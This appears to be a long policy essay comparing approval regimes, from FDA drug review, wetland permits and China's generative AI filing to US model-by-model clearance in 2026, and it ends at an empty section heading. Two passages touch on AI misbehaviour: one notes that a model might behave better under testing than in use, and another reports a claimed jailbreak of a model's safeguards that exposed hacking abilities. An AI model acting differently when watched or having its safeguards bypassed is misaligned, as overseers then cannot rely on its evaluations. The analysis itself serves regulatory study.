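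### From drug trials to a decision

A company first tests a promising new molecule on animals, then must register it with the FDA as an investigational new drug before trying it on people. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, mostly in healthy volunteers, and Phase II and III trials measure safety and effectiveness in patients. The company puts the results and manufacturing data into a new drug application, and the FDA decides from this very large file whether the company may sell the drug. After approval, the agency can order more trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label, or take the drug off the market.

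*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) treats FDA drug approval as the standard example of approval regulation and stresses that the tests and the veto strengthen each other. Because the FDA can refuse a drug, it can set requirements for how companies run their trials. It usually wants more evidence than companies would want for themselves, so they test more. Most of the system's cost therefore comes from the trials, and comparatively little from the final decision.

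Under a 1906 law, the government could inspect drugs and remove them only after they went on sale. Congress added FDA review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962.

The FDA normally takes 10 to 12 months to review a new drug, according to McGovern's *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (2026). For generic drugs, which are copies of existing medicines, the law allows 180 days. If the FDA misses a deadline, the applicant still has to wait for approval before selling the drug. Under the Hepburn bill of 1908, by contrast, a company would have gained protection if officials said nothing for thirty days.

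A company whose drug the FDA refuses to approve has a right to a hearing, and can then ask a federal appeals court to overturn the decision. Few companies go that far. The FDA normally sends a letter listing what is wrong with the application, and the company can do more tests and try again. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies earn the most from their newest products, so they want the agency's good opinion for the next application. This encourages them to obey the rules, but it probably also makes them put up with unfair treatment.

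### Delay and established firms

In 2006 the FDA failed to finish reviewing 46 percent of 989 generic applications within the 180-day limit, according to Drug Store News' *Report shows FDA slow in generics application reviews*. In a sample of 105 late applications, it had not started reviewing 70 percent by the deadline. Applicants were partly to blame for slow approvals, because the FDA approved only 4 percent of the applications it reviewed that year and most of the others did not meet its standards. A late generic mainly costs patients money, because they can already buy the original drug. With a new drug, both delaying approval and approving a bad drug can lead to deaths.

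Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, explain why permits tend to favour firms that already have one. These firms have already collected most of the data and know how the process works, while a newcomer has to pay for both. Much of this cost is the same for a small firm as for a large one. Biber and Ruhl cite a study that found that firms were larger, on average, in more heavily regulated manufacturing industries, though some of those industries might have large firms anyway.

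Established drug companies have another advantage. Carpenter and Ezell write that a good reputation with the regulator can raise a company's chance of approval and shorten its wait. Two companies with equally good drugs could therefore get different treatment even if every official is honest.

### Bribes in the generic-drug office

In the late 1980s, several companies bribed the officials who reviewed generic drug applications. Generic drugs should be the hardest part of this system to corrupt, because the questions are narrow. The applicant does not have to repeat the large trials, but it has to show that its copy is equivalent to the original, that the label is adequate, and that it can manufacture the drug properly.

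A chemist checked the manufacturing methods, summarized all three parts of the review, and recommended whether to approve the drug. The head of the chemist's branch assigned each application, and some chemists were much faster than others. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA’s Generic-Drug Reviews Criticized*, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reported in August 1989 that the FDA could favour a company by giving its application to a fast chemist and punish a competitor by choosing a slow one. A chemist with several applications for the same drug could also tell one company about its mistakes before telling the others about theirs. The first company to sell a copy usually makes the most money from it, so companies had a reason to pay for a lead of a few months.

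By July 1989 investigators had implicated seven of the 30 chemists and consumer information officers in the FDA's generic division, according to Pink Sheet's *Generic Drug Probe Includes Two More FDAers Being Investigated by US Attorney*. Pink Sheet also reported that one chemist, Charles Chang, admitted taking more than $78,000. American Therapeutics paid a $1 million fine, and Pink Sheet linked its former president to payments of over $60,000 to four officials. By July 1992, 29 people, five of whom worked for the FDA, and eight companies had pleaded guilty to fraud or corruption or been convicted at trial.

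Ashok Patel, a senior vice-president at Par Pharmaceuticals, paid about $4,500 to an FDA branch chief who supervised the chemists reviewing Par's applications. He later argued that the payment had nothing to do with drug approvals. The sentencing judge had seen no evidence that the official did Par a favour, but compared the money to insurance, since a friendly official would not hide Par's applications. FDA's *Ashok Patel; Denial of Hearing and Final Debarment Order* (1994) cites this comparison in barring him for life from working for any company with an approved or pending drug application. Congress had given the FDA this power in 1992 in response to the scandal.

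A New York legislator who took bank shares could help refuse a rival's charter outright. The FDA's chemists had less power, because published standards limited what they could approve or reject, but they could still hurry one application and neglect another. The companies paid them mainly for speed and goodwill, which the standards did not cover.

The FDA was slow to correct this. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Generic Drug Approval Process* (September 1992) found that branch chiefs were still choosing the reviewers, whose backlogs ranged from 5 to 53 applications. Five companies had applied on the same day to sell ketoprofen, a painkiller, and one chemist got all five applications, which FDA policy forbade. Since 1989 the agency had written 30 guides on procedure, on topics such as telephone inquiries and the shredding of drafts,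 but the inspectors could find none that explained how to review an application properly. They suggested giving each application to the next available reviewer, so that branch chiefs would no longer choose. The FDA's parent agency accepted their recommendations.

Reviewing applications strictly in order makes favouritism harder, but it can slow the system. When the inspector general's office studied the delays of 2006, it partly blamed the FDA's "first-in, first-reviewed" policy, because reviewers did not deal with the straightforward applications first.

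### Vouchers for faster review

In June 2025 the FDA began openly choosing some new drugs for faster review. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, offered vouchers meant to cut the wait to one or two months. A drug qualified if it served at least one of five national priorities, such as affordability or moving production to the United States. The standards for approval did not change. By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than normal.

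Critics suspected that the vouchers favoured companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by lowering their prices. *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026) reports that experts repeatedly questioned how the FDA chose the recipients. This doesn't prove favouritism, because affordability was a published criterion, and a company that pleased the president by cutting prices could also have qualified on the merits. But the criteria were so broad that outsiders can't easily tell a political favour from an honest decision. The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the FDA had shelved the program, but HHS denies this.

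### An FDA for AI

Gary Marcus asked the Senate for FDA-like safety reviews of AI in 2023, but he did not say how much of the drug system would apply to AI. Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell set out the conditions that make the drug system workable. The regulator can identify the product and the companies that make it. It knows how to measure the main risks, can see whether a company has done the tests, and has a good chance of catching anyone who sells an unapproved drug. Doctors and insurers also help by mostly avoiding unapproved drugs. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell thought that frontier AI did not yet meet these conditions.

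An AI model is harder to define as a product than a drug is. A drug is the same molecule in every patient, so doctors can learn about it from the combined experience of thousands of patients. But a company that uses an AI model can fine-tune it (train it further for its own purposes) or connect it to software that gives it new abilities. An approval authority would have to decide which changes created a new product that needed its own approval, and whether an accident with one version was evidence about the others. The company making a risky change might also know too little about the original model to test it properly.

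The probabilities of harm from AI are also unknown. Drug reviewers look for liver damage because many drugs strain the liver, and trials can show how often it happens. Nobody has comparable figures for how often an AI model would help someone start an epidemic. The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and Ezell think AI is worse than this, because some of the possible harms may not have been identified.

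In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave, but they mostly look for problems they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They add that training might lead an advanced model to behave better in tests than in use.

AI harms can also spread beyond a model's users. A dangerous drug mostly hurts the people who take it, and a drug that fails its trials can sit on a shelf. But a stolen AI model, or a similar one built in a country with weaker rules, could harm people who had never used it. This strengthens the case for licensing training as well as release, and it means countries would need to coordinate their rules more closely than they do for drugs.

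Even the FDA has trouble enforcing its decisions. In 2008 it approved some new drugs on the condition that their makers do further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments. Regulators watch banks much more closely. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing similar existed for AI developers.

Carpenter and Ezell still think that approval regulation could eventually work for AI. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the owners of data centres might notice an unreported project, and the expense may keep the number of developers small. Governments could start with lighter rules, such as registration and reports of accidents, and use what they learn to develop better tests. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. Countries also don't always compete by weakening their rules, as the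 states of New Jersey and Delaware did. European drug regulators used to demand less evidence than the FDA but moved towards the American standard.

This gradual approach could fail if the first catastrophe is too severe to learn from. Carpenter and Ezell raise this objection and cite others who think the worst risks may call for strict rules at the start. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering approval regulation, and mentions that the FDA has approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. But those devices have specific medical purposes, so they are much easier to define as products than frontier models. *Certified Safe* also lists three urgent steps to prepare for approval regulation and four more that governments should seriously pursue before applying it to frontier models. It therefore agrees with Carpenter and Ezell that governments were not ready in 2024, but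 argues more strongly for starting to prepare.

Critics' strongest point against case-by-case approval is about unknown probabilities, since an authority can't enforce a test that nobody has invented. General licensing has the same problem, because a published list of tests would miss the same dangers.

### Two kinds of wetland permit

Section 404 of the Clean Water Act prohibits putting dredged or fill material into protected waters, including many wetlands, without a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. A landowner who wants an individual permit must describe the project in detail. The Corps then publishes a notice, and officials study the site and often negotiate changes before they decide.

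The Corps does most of the work on a general permit before anyone applies. It defines a type of activity, concludes that the activity will do little harm even if many people do it, and then allows anyone who follows the conditions to proceed. An article from the Cato Institute cites minor road crossings and work on river banks as examples. Some general permits require the landowner to notify the Corps first. A general permit lasts no more than five years, and the Corps can revoke it earlier after a public hearing.

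In *The economics of environmental regulation by licensing*, Sunding and Zilberman (2002) found that the average applicant for an individual permit spent 788 days and $271,596. For a nationwide permit, the main kind of general permit, the averages were 313 days and $28,915. Preparing the application took 383 of the 788 days, so the Corps was responsible for only part of the wait. The costs exclude project changes and work to make up for lost wetlands.

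Chief Justice John Roberts quoted the figures for individual permits in *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), according to Mondaq's *David Sunding's research cited in Supreme Court's decision*. The Court ruled that a company did not have to apply for a permit before challenging the Corps's claim that its land contained protected waters.

The average costs differ by about $243,000, but a general permit would not have saved the average individual applicant that much. General permits are only for projects with minimal effects, so individual applicants tend to have larger sites and more opponents. A big housing estate would need more surveys and legal advice than a small road crossing under any system. If surveys and legal advice cost the average individual applicant $200,000 under either permit, the individual process would add only about $72,000.

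Selection can also hide some of the cost of individual permits. A developer who builds fewer houses to avoid needing an individual permit loses money, but neither average includes that loss. A fairer test would compare projects just above and just below the size limit for a general permit. In any case, 313 days is a long time to wait for a general permit, since the Corps has already published its conditions.

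### When a general permit suits

Biber and Ruhl propose choosing between general and individual permits by asking how much harm an activity could do and how much it varies from case to case. Variation matters because officials gain little by studying similar cases separately. Biber and Ruhl favour general permits when both harm and variation are small, and individual permits when both are large. For activities in between, they suggest a mixture, such as a general permit that requires more information from applicants.

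They allow exceptions, for instance when individual permits would shut out small businesses or overwhelm the agency. But one such reason alone usually doesn't justify a general permit, particularly if that reason is political resistance.

The Corps has used general permits for projects that could do a great deal of harm. Legal Planet's *Of pipelines protests and general permits* (2016) says a general permit makes sense for a local power line with one pole in a wetland, but not for an oil pipeline hundreds of miles long. In *General Permits*, Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016) accept Biber and Ruhl's theory but complain that agencies like the Corps often abuse general permits. Officials can use a general permit to favour a whole industry by defining the category generously, without making a decision about any single company.

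General permits also give opponents less chance to object. The Corps announces each application for an individual permit, and opponents can comment and later sue. The public can comment on a general permit when the Corps writes it, but may never hear about the projects that use it.

Frontier models could do serious harm, so Biber and Ruhl's test would not support a purely general permit for them. It is less clear how much the models differ from each other. If several developers train similar models with the same known dangers, published conditions and a notice to the authority might be enough, but a model with a new kind of ability would need its own review. But if officials examine each use of a general permit too closely, a court may treat the result as an individual decision and require the full procedure.

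### Five models or five hundred

The number of decisions also matters. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) compares rules, which lawmakers spell out in advance, with standards such as "reasonable care", which a court interprets after someone has acted. Rules usually cost more to write than standards but less each time someone applies them, so a rule is the better choice when the same question comes up often. The argument also applies to approval before release, if the authority takes the place of the court.

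Let *F* be the yearly cost of writing and updating a general rule, *r* the cost of checking one model against it, *c* the cost of deciding on one model without it, and *n* the number of models a year. The rule is cheaper if *F* + *nr* is less than *nc*, that is, if *n* is greater than *F*/(*c* − *r*).

Suppose the rule costs $40 million a year, each check costs $0.5 million, and each separate decision costs $3 million. These numbers are invented and include the developers' costs as well as the government's.

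| Models a year | General rule | Separate decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $42.5 million | $15 million |
| 500 | $290 million | $1,500 million |

The two methods cost the same at 16 models a year. If each firm in Ball and Ramakrishnan's industry of five to ten firms released two models a year, the total would be 10 to 20, so either method could be cheaper. But if every fine-tuned version needed approval, there could easily be more than five hundred approvals a year. So how the product is defined also affects which method is cheaper.

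This calculation leaves out the cost of mistakes. Let *H* be the cost of a catastrophe, and let *p* be the chance that the authority lets through a model that causes one. Each method has an additional expected cost of *npH*, with its own value of *p*. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and the general rule lets through one more catastrophic model in every 10,000 than separate decisions would. That adds $10 million per model to the expected cost of the rule. The rule saves only $2.5 million per model in administration, so it is more expensive however many models there are. With five hundred models, it costs $5,290 million, while separate decisions still cost $1,500 million.

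But officials who decide case by case might make more mistakes than a rule would. They could be overworked, under political pressure, or bribed, as the FDA's chemists were. If the officials, rather than the rule, let through the extra one in 10,000, separate decisions on five models would cost $65 million, compared with $42.5 million for the rule.

An extra error rate of one in 40,000 would cancel the rule's saving on each model. Nobody could detect such a small difference in the record of a few hundred models, so experience is unlikely to show which method is safer before a catastrophe happens. The averages also don't show how the mistakes are distributed. A gap in a general rule, like the flaw in the Illinois bond rule, can affect every firm at once.

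Carpenter and Ezell warn against adopting the strictest rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world, and say regulators should also consider how people would respond to the danger. Refusing or delaying a safe model also does harm, which could be large if the model would have helped to find new medicines. Case-by-case approval is worth that harm only if the reviewers find dangers that a published list of tests would miss.

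## China's registration of generative AI services

China decides case by case whether to allow generative AI services offered to the public, and in 2026 it has cleared them at a rate of about 600 a year. The rules call this process *bei'an*, or filing, which in Chinese law normally means giving the government information for its records.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the main rules with six other departments in July 2023. According to *The Balance between Regulation and Innovation in China's Generative AI Rules* (Kawashima, 2025), an April draft was much stricter and covered the development of models as well as services. The final text (in English, AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023) applies to anyone who offers the mainland public a service that generates text, images, audio or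 video, including through an API. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and are responsible for what their services produce.

Article 17 also requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, found that this covers all the usual public chatbots and image generators, and perhaps some products meant only for businesses.

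A company that builds an app on a model that someone else has filed has a lighter duty, called registration. The company applies to a local cyberspace office and does not have to submit a security assessment report. Under both filing and registration, the app must show users the model's name and official number.

### One application, step by step

If a company in Guangzhou has trained its own chatbot, the city industry bureau's *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large-Model Filing and Registration* tells it to get a form from the provincial cyberspace office and then assess its own system.

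The company can follow a national standard for the assessment. The standard has been in force since 1 November 2025, and CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) translates it. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, age discrimination and breach of copyright. The company writes its own test questions to cover these risks, draws a random sample of the questions, and checks the chatbot's answers.

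| Test | Questions written | Questions drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The question counts are all minimums. The third test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject. Its questions cover topics such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the chatbot may refuse at most 15 of the 300.

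The company also samples its training data. People check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be free of illegal or harmful content. Software checks a tenth of all the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must pass. The company uses a list of at least 10,000 keywords to help filter what users type and what the chatbot writes, and should update the list every week.

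The company then sends the provincial office its assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, keyword list and test questions. It also supplies two kinds of test account, one with the content filters on and one with them off, so officials can see what the model writes without the filters. If the papers or the tests are unsatisfactory, the office says what to change and the company applies again. If both are satisfactory, the office forwards the application to the CAC, which reviews the papers again and does its own technical assessment. Companies that pass receive a filing number, and those that fail at this stage have to start the filing again.

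### From filing to permission

Sheehan wrote in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that officials had begun treating registration like a licence by "withholding their official acceptance" until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, reported nearly the opposite. She said lawyers had observed that many firms now only had to register their security assessments with local offices and did not need a licence before launch. Loesel (2026) repeated the licensing claim in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* to warn against American vetting, but added no evidence for it.

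The written rules support Zhang. Article 17 of the 2023 measures refers to the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, which require a provider to file within ten working days of starting its service, so the service may already be running when the provider files. Liu (2025), in *A Review of the Dilemma Faced by Algorithmic Recommendation Service Regarding Filing Obligations*, quotes the next article of those provisions, under which officials must accept and publish a filing if the papers are complete, with no discretion over whether the model is good enough. A separate article of the 2023 measures requires a permit only where another law does.

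The way registration works in practice supports Sheehan's view. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had taken companies through the process, and they described a second procedure that the CAC had set up for generative AI alongside the older algorithm filing. The algorithm filing was still largely a formality, but the new procedure could involve several rounds of testing and retraining before the CAC was satisfied. "Practice started first," one lawyer explained, "and then formal law-making may follow later."

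The Guangzhou guide is better evidence than the interviews, because a government office wrote it for applicants, and it requires them to pass technical tests to get a filing number. Sheehan's claim therefore needs only a small correction. Officials added a new review under the same article and kept the old name, rather than simply becoming stricter about the original filing. Zhang's description fits both the old filing and the lighter route for apps built on filed models.

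Private companies helped enforce the requirement. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. According to *Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment for Generative AI Services* (Xie and Zhao, 2023), the store told the developers that they lacked the permits needed to operate in China.

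Chinese legal scholars disagree about what kind of act a filing is. Liu sorts their views into four groups, which treat filing as a permit, an official confirmation, a notice to the government, or record-keeping that does not change the company's rights. He favours the last. He rejects the permit view partly because he thinks filing only collects information and does not directly grant or restrict rights. That may be true of the old filing, but it does not match the Guangzhou procedure. He also objects that a barrier to entry would hold back the technology, which is an argument about what the law should be.

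Chinese regulators were using filing as a form of licensing before generative AI. *Types of Administrative Filing in Practice and the Path to Legality* (Wang, 2023) says that a duty to file should not forbid anyone to do anything, and lists "filing-style licensing" among the ways regulators abuse filing. *The Present State and Future Course of Generative AI Algorithm Filing*, a Chinese study of 2025, proposes giving officials a clear duty to receive papers, review procedure and tell applicants what to correct. If officials did no more than that, filing would be much closer to general licensing.

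### How far the standard limits discretion

The Chinese system is less like general licensing than its published pass marks make it look. By its own terms, the standard is only a "reference" for the authorities, as is the appendix that gives the sizes of the question sets. Officials can use their own questions, and Bit Wise found no official account of what they test. A company could pass on its own 3,000 questions and still have its application sent back. Mississippi's general incorporation law similarly let the governor withhold approval from a company that met every condition.

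Some of the 31 risks also take judgment to apply. For example, two reviewers might reasonably disagree about whether a blunt answer on air pollution counts as "harming the national image". With the standard, applicants at least know what to prepare. Before it existed, they had to find out what officials wanted through informal exchanges.

It is hard to tell whether officials favour particular companies, because the CAC publishes only the services it approves and outsiders can't compare them with the rest. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company can always adjust its model and try again. But some companies may spend a long time doing this while their competitors are already on the market. The FDA's chemists took bribes to give companies this kind of advantage, and they worked under narrower standards than the CAC's officials do.

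Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, along with universities and state institutes. These large companies know the technology, which is a good reason to involve them, but they could also steer the tests towards things they already did.

### Numbers, waiting times and small firms

The CAC's totals have grown quickly. The figures below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* for 2024, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Yicai's *124 More Generative AI Services Complete Filing in July and August* (2026) and, for October, the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026).

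| Date | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The volume is therefore close to the five hundred models a year at which a general rule looked much cheaper than separate decisions. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering a full review only for riskier models. The lighter route, registration with local offices, relieves some of the pressure. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 apps while the CAC cleared 133 full filings.

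Information on waiting times is poor. ChinaTalk's *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms* cites a news article from the early months of the system that put the process at two to three months, with one employee in contact with regulators almost three times a week. AppInChina, a consultancy that sells help with such applications, gives a figure of up to 40 working days in *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*, but this apparently refers to the ordinary algorithm filing. Even three months is much shorter than the FDA's review of a new drug. A wait of that length could still matter if a competitor releases a better model in the meantime, and a company that has to retrain its model will wait longer.

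The refusal rate is unknown. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45 percent had completed the filing. The CAC had not necessarily turned down the rest, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

Small firms can evidently get through, at least by the lighter route, which spares them the cost of training a model and preparing the assessment report. The full route's fixed costs are a heavier burden for them. At two minutes each, reading the 4,000 training items would take one person more than three working weeks, and that is for text alone. A start-up that can afford to train a competitive model can probably afford these costs too, so the uncertain wait may be the greater burden.

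MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in those six months, when the CAC cleared only 240 services. These figures show that the rules have not stopped people from founding AI companies, but they are weak evidence of how many firms the review keeps out, because a new company may serve only businesses, build on a filed model, or never launch anything. Successful filings are fairly concentrated in Beijing. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Adds 22 Filed Generative AI Services* (2026) counts 319 there by late September, more than a quarter of the national total.

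Foreign investors may find filing harder, AppInChina says, but some succeed. According to a headline listed in Yicai's *133 More Generative AI Services Complete Filing in September and October* (2026), Apple extended its filing for Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops in November 2026.

### Political content and catastrophic risk

Chinese officials can test a model before release and keep it off the market, a power many governments lack. They use it mainly to control content. All the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed expected the tests to centre on content, and Zou and Zhang describe the 2023 measures as aimed particularly at the safety and security of content. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* describes an earlier version of the standard as mostly about preventing output that the Communist Party finds objectionable, which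 it says includes pornography and defamation as well as criticism of the Party.

None of the 31 risks in the final standard is about help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or a model escaping human control. Officials could treat instructions for a weapon as a danger to national security or as content that other laws prohibit, which are both on the list. But the tests assess only a chatbot's replies to single questions, not what a determined user could achieve with it or what it might do as an agent working alone for hours.

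The pass marks are also unsuitable for rare and severe harms. The promotion of terrorism is on the list, but a company needs only 50 questions about it among the 2,000, so a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25. A chatbot could give harmful answers to all 25 and still pass, because the standard allows 100 bad answers in total. The refusal test would also contain only about 12 questions on terrorism, and the chatbot may wrongly answer 15. Adding biological weapons to the list would therefore achieve little without a separate pass mark for them. A 90 percent average makes more sense for insults or factual errors, where one bad answer does limited damage.

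Officials might catch such a model in their own tests if they have the expertise. Sheehan cites a Wall Street Journal account of an early meeting at which CAC officials showed little understanding of how ByteDance's algorithms worked, though he adds that the regulators have developed since then. The system does give officials continuing access, since providers must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. Bit Wise reports that the CAC also seems to stay in contact with companies after launch. The standard calls for companies to repeat their own safety assessments after important updates to a model.

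In 2026 officials extended supervision to new kinds of product. Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (July 2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that separate measures on human-like interactive services came into force that month. The CAC's autumn list includes a service described this way, the first in its recent announcements. The bulletin also reports that the first stage of a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products. That is over six times the number of services and apps that had completed either route by October, so much enforcement evidently happens outside the review. The state planning agency said the same month that it would speed up work on a general AI law, which could settle whether officials may refuse a complete filing.

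The 2023 measures do not cover a model that a company uses only internally. A developer could train a very capable system and use it for its own research without filing anything under the measures, even though the system could be stolen.

The measures also do not mention open weights. They regulate services, so a company that turns downloaded weights into a chatbot for the mainland public has to file, but it is unclear whether publishing the weights is itself a service. The CAC has no control over someone abroad who downloads the weights and runs them privately.

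The requirements that come closest to covering such models apply to models that run on a user's own device. The standard requires the provider to activate the service through an official channel, install a keyword filter on the device, keep safety logs, and send updates when the device goes online. The CAC cleared seven such services for phones in July and August 2026 and three more by the end of October. These safeguards depend on the provider's software, which a person running published weights on an ordinary computer can leave out.

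## The United States in 2026, model-by-model clearance without a licensing law

For several weeks in the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI kept their newest models off the general market until U.S. officials were satisfied. Unlike China's internet regulator, the American government had no filing requirement on which to base a review of AI models, and an order President Trump signed that June disclaimed any licensing of them.

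### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model that could find software security flaws unusually quickly and precisely. The company thought it unsafe to release to the public and gave access only to selected organizations, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Trump's administration had spent its first year removing AI rules, including President Biden's order asking developers to run safety evaluations. Mythos alarmed officials enough that they reconsidered. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, the White House was soon weighing a formal review of all new models, though some officials wanted the government only to see each model before release, without the power to block it. The Commerce Department also signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios'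 *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that infighting over how restrictive and mandatory to make the scheme delayed the president's order for weeks.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a threshold using classified tests of models' cyberattack and cyberdefence capabilities. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

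Every step is voluntary. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public then waits. It also has no provision for what happens if the testers find something dangerous. Its threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks.

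The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) criticizes the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and takes comments before adopting it.

### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordering it to get an individual licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public after blocking it from cybersecurity tasks. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to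 Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter followed a warning from another American company, according to press reports cited in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company had told senior officials that researchers could get past Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and reach its full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic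 had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no technical finding that would let outsiders judge.

The legal basis was new. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. He relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

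This probably did not cover ordinary customers. Someone in Canada who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the weights. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. The regulation on military intelligence concerns listed countries, while Lutnick's letter covered foreigners from every country.

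The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the first model's answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Export rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States already exempt the compiled form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the original code. The government had a better case for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, since the essay accepts that access to weights probably counts as a release of technology.

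No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, writing that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned to the public the next day, 19 days after the first letter. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. This gave the government a say over future models, though Lutnick's first letter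 had covered only those two. He kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when Anthropic's models went offline. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners. On 26 June, OpenAI gave it to around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer".

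The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had approval for a broad launch, and GPT-5.6 became generally available two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also quotes a White House official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies."

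This is correct as a description of the law, since OpenAI could have refused the request without breaking any rule. But Lutnick had told Altman that he wanted all the relevant parts of government to have tested and approved the model, according to Axios' source. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the long-term default, and that it was accepting the limits as "the strongest path to broader availability". Two weeks earlier, it had seen a competitor lose its best models overnight. This is a clear example of de facto licensing, because OpenAI accepted a restriction that it disliked and that the law did not require.

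### Partner lists and the secret framework
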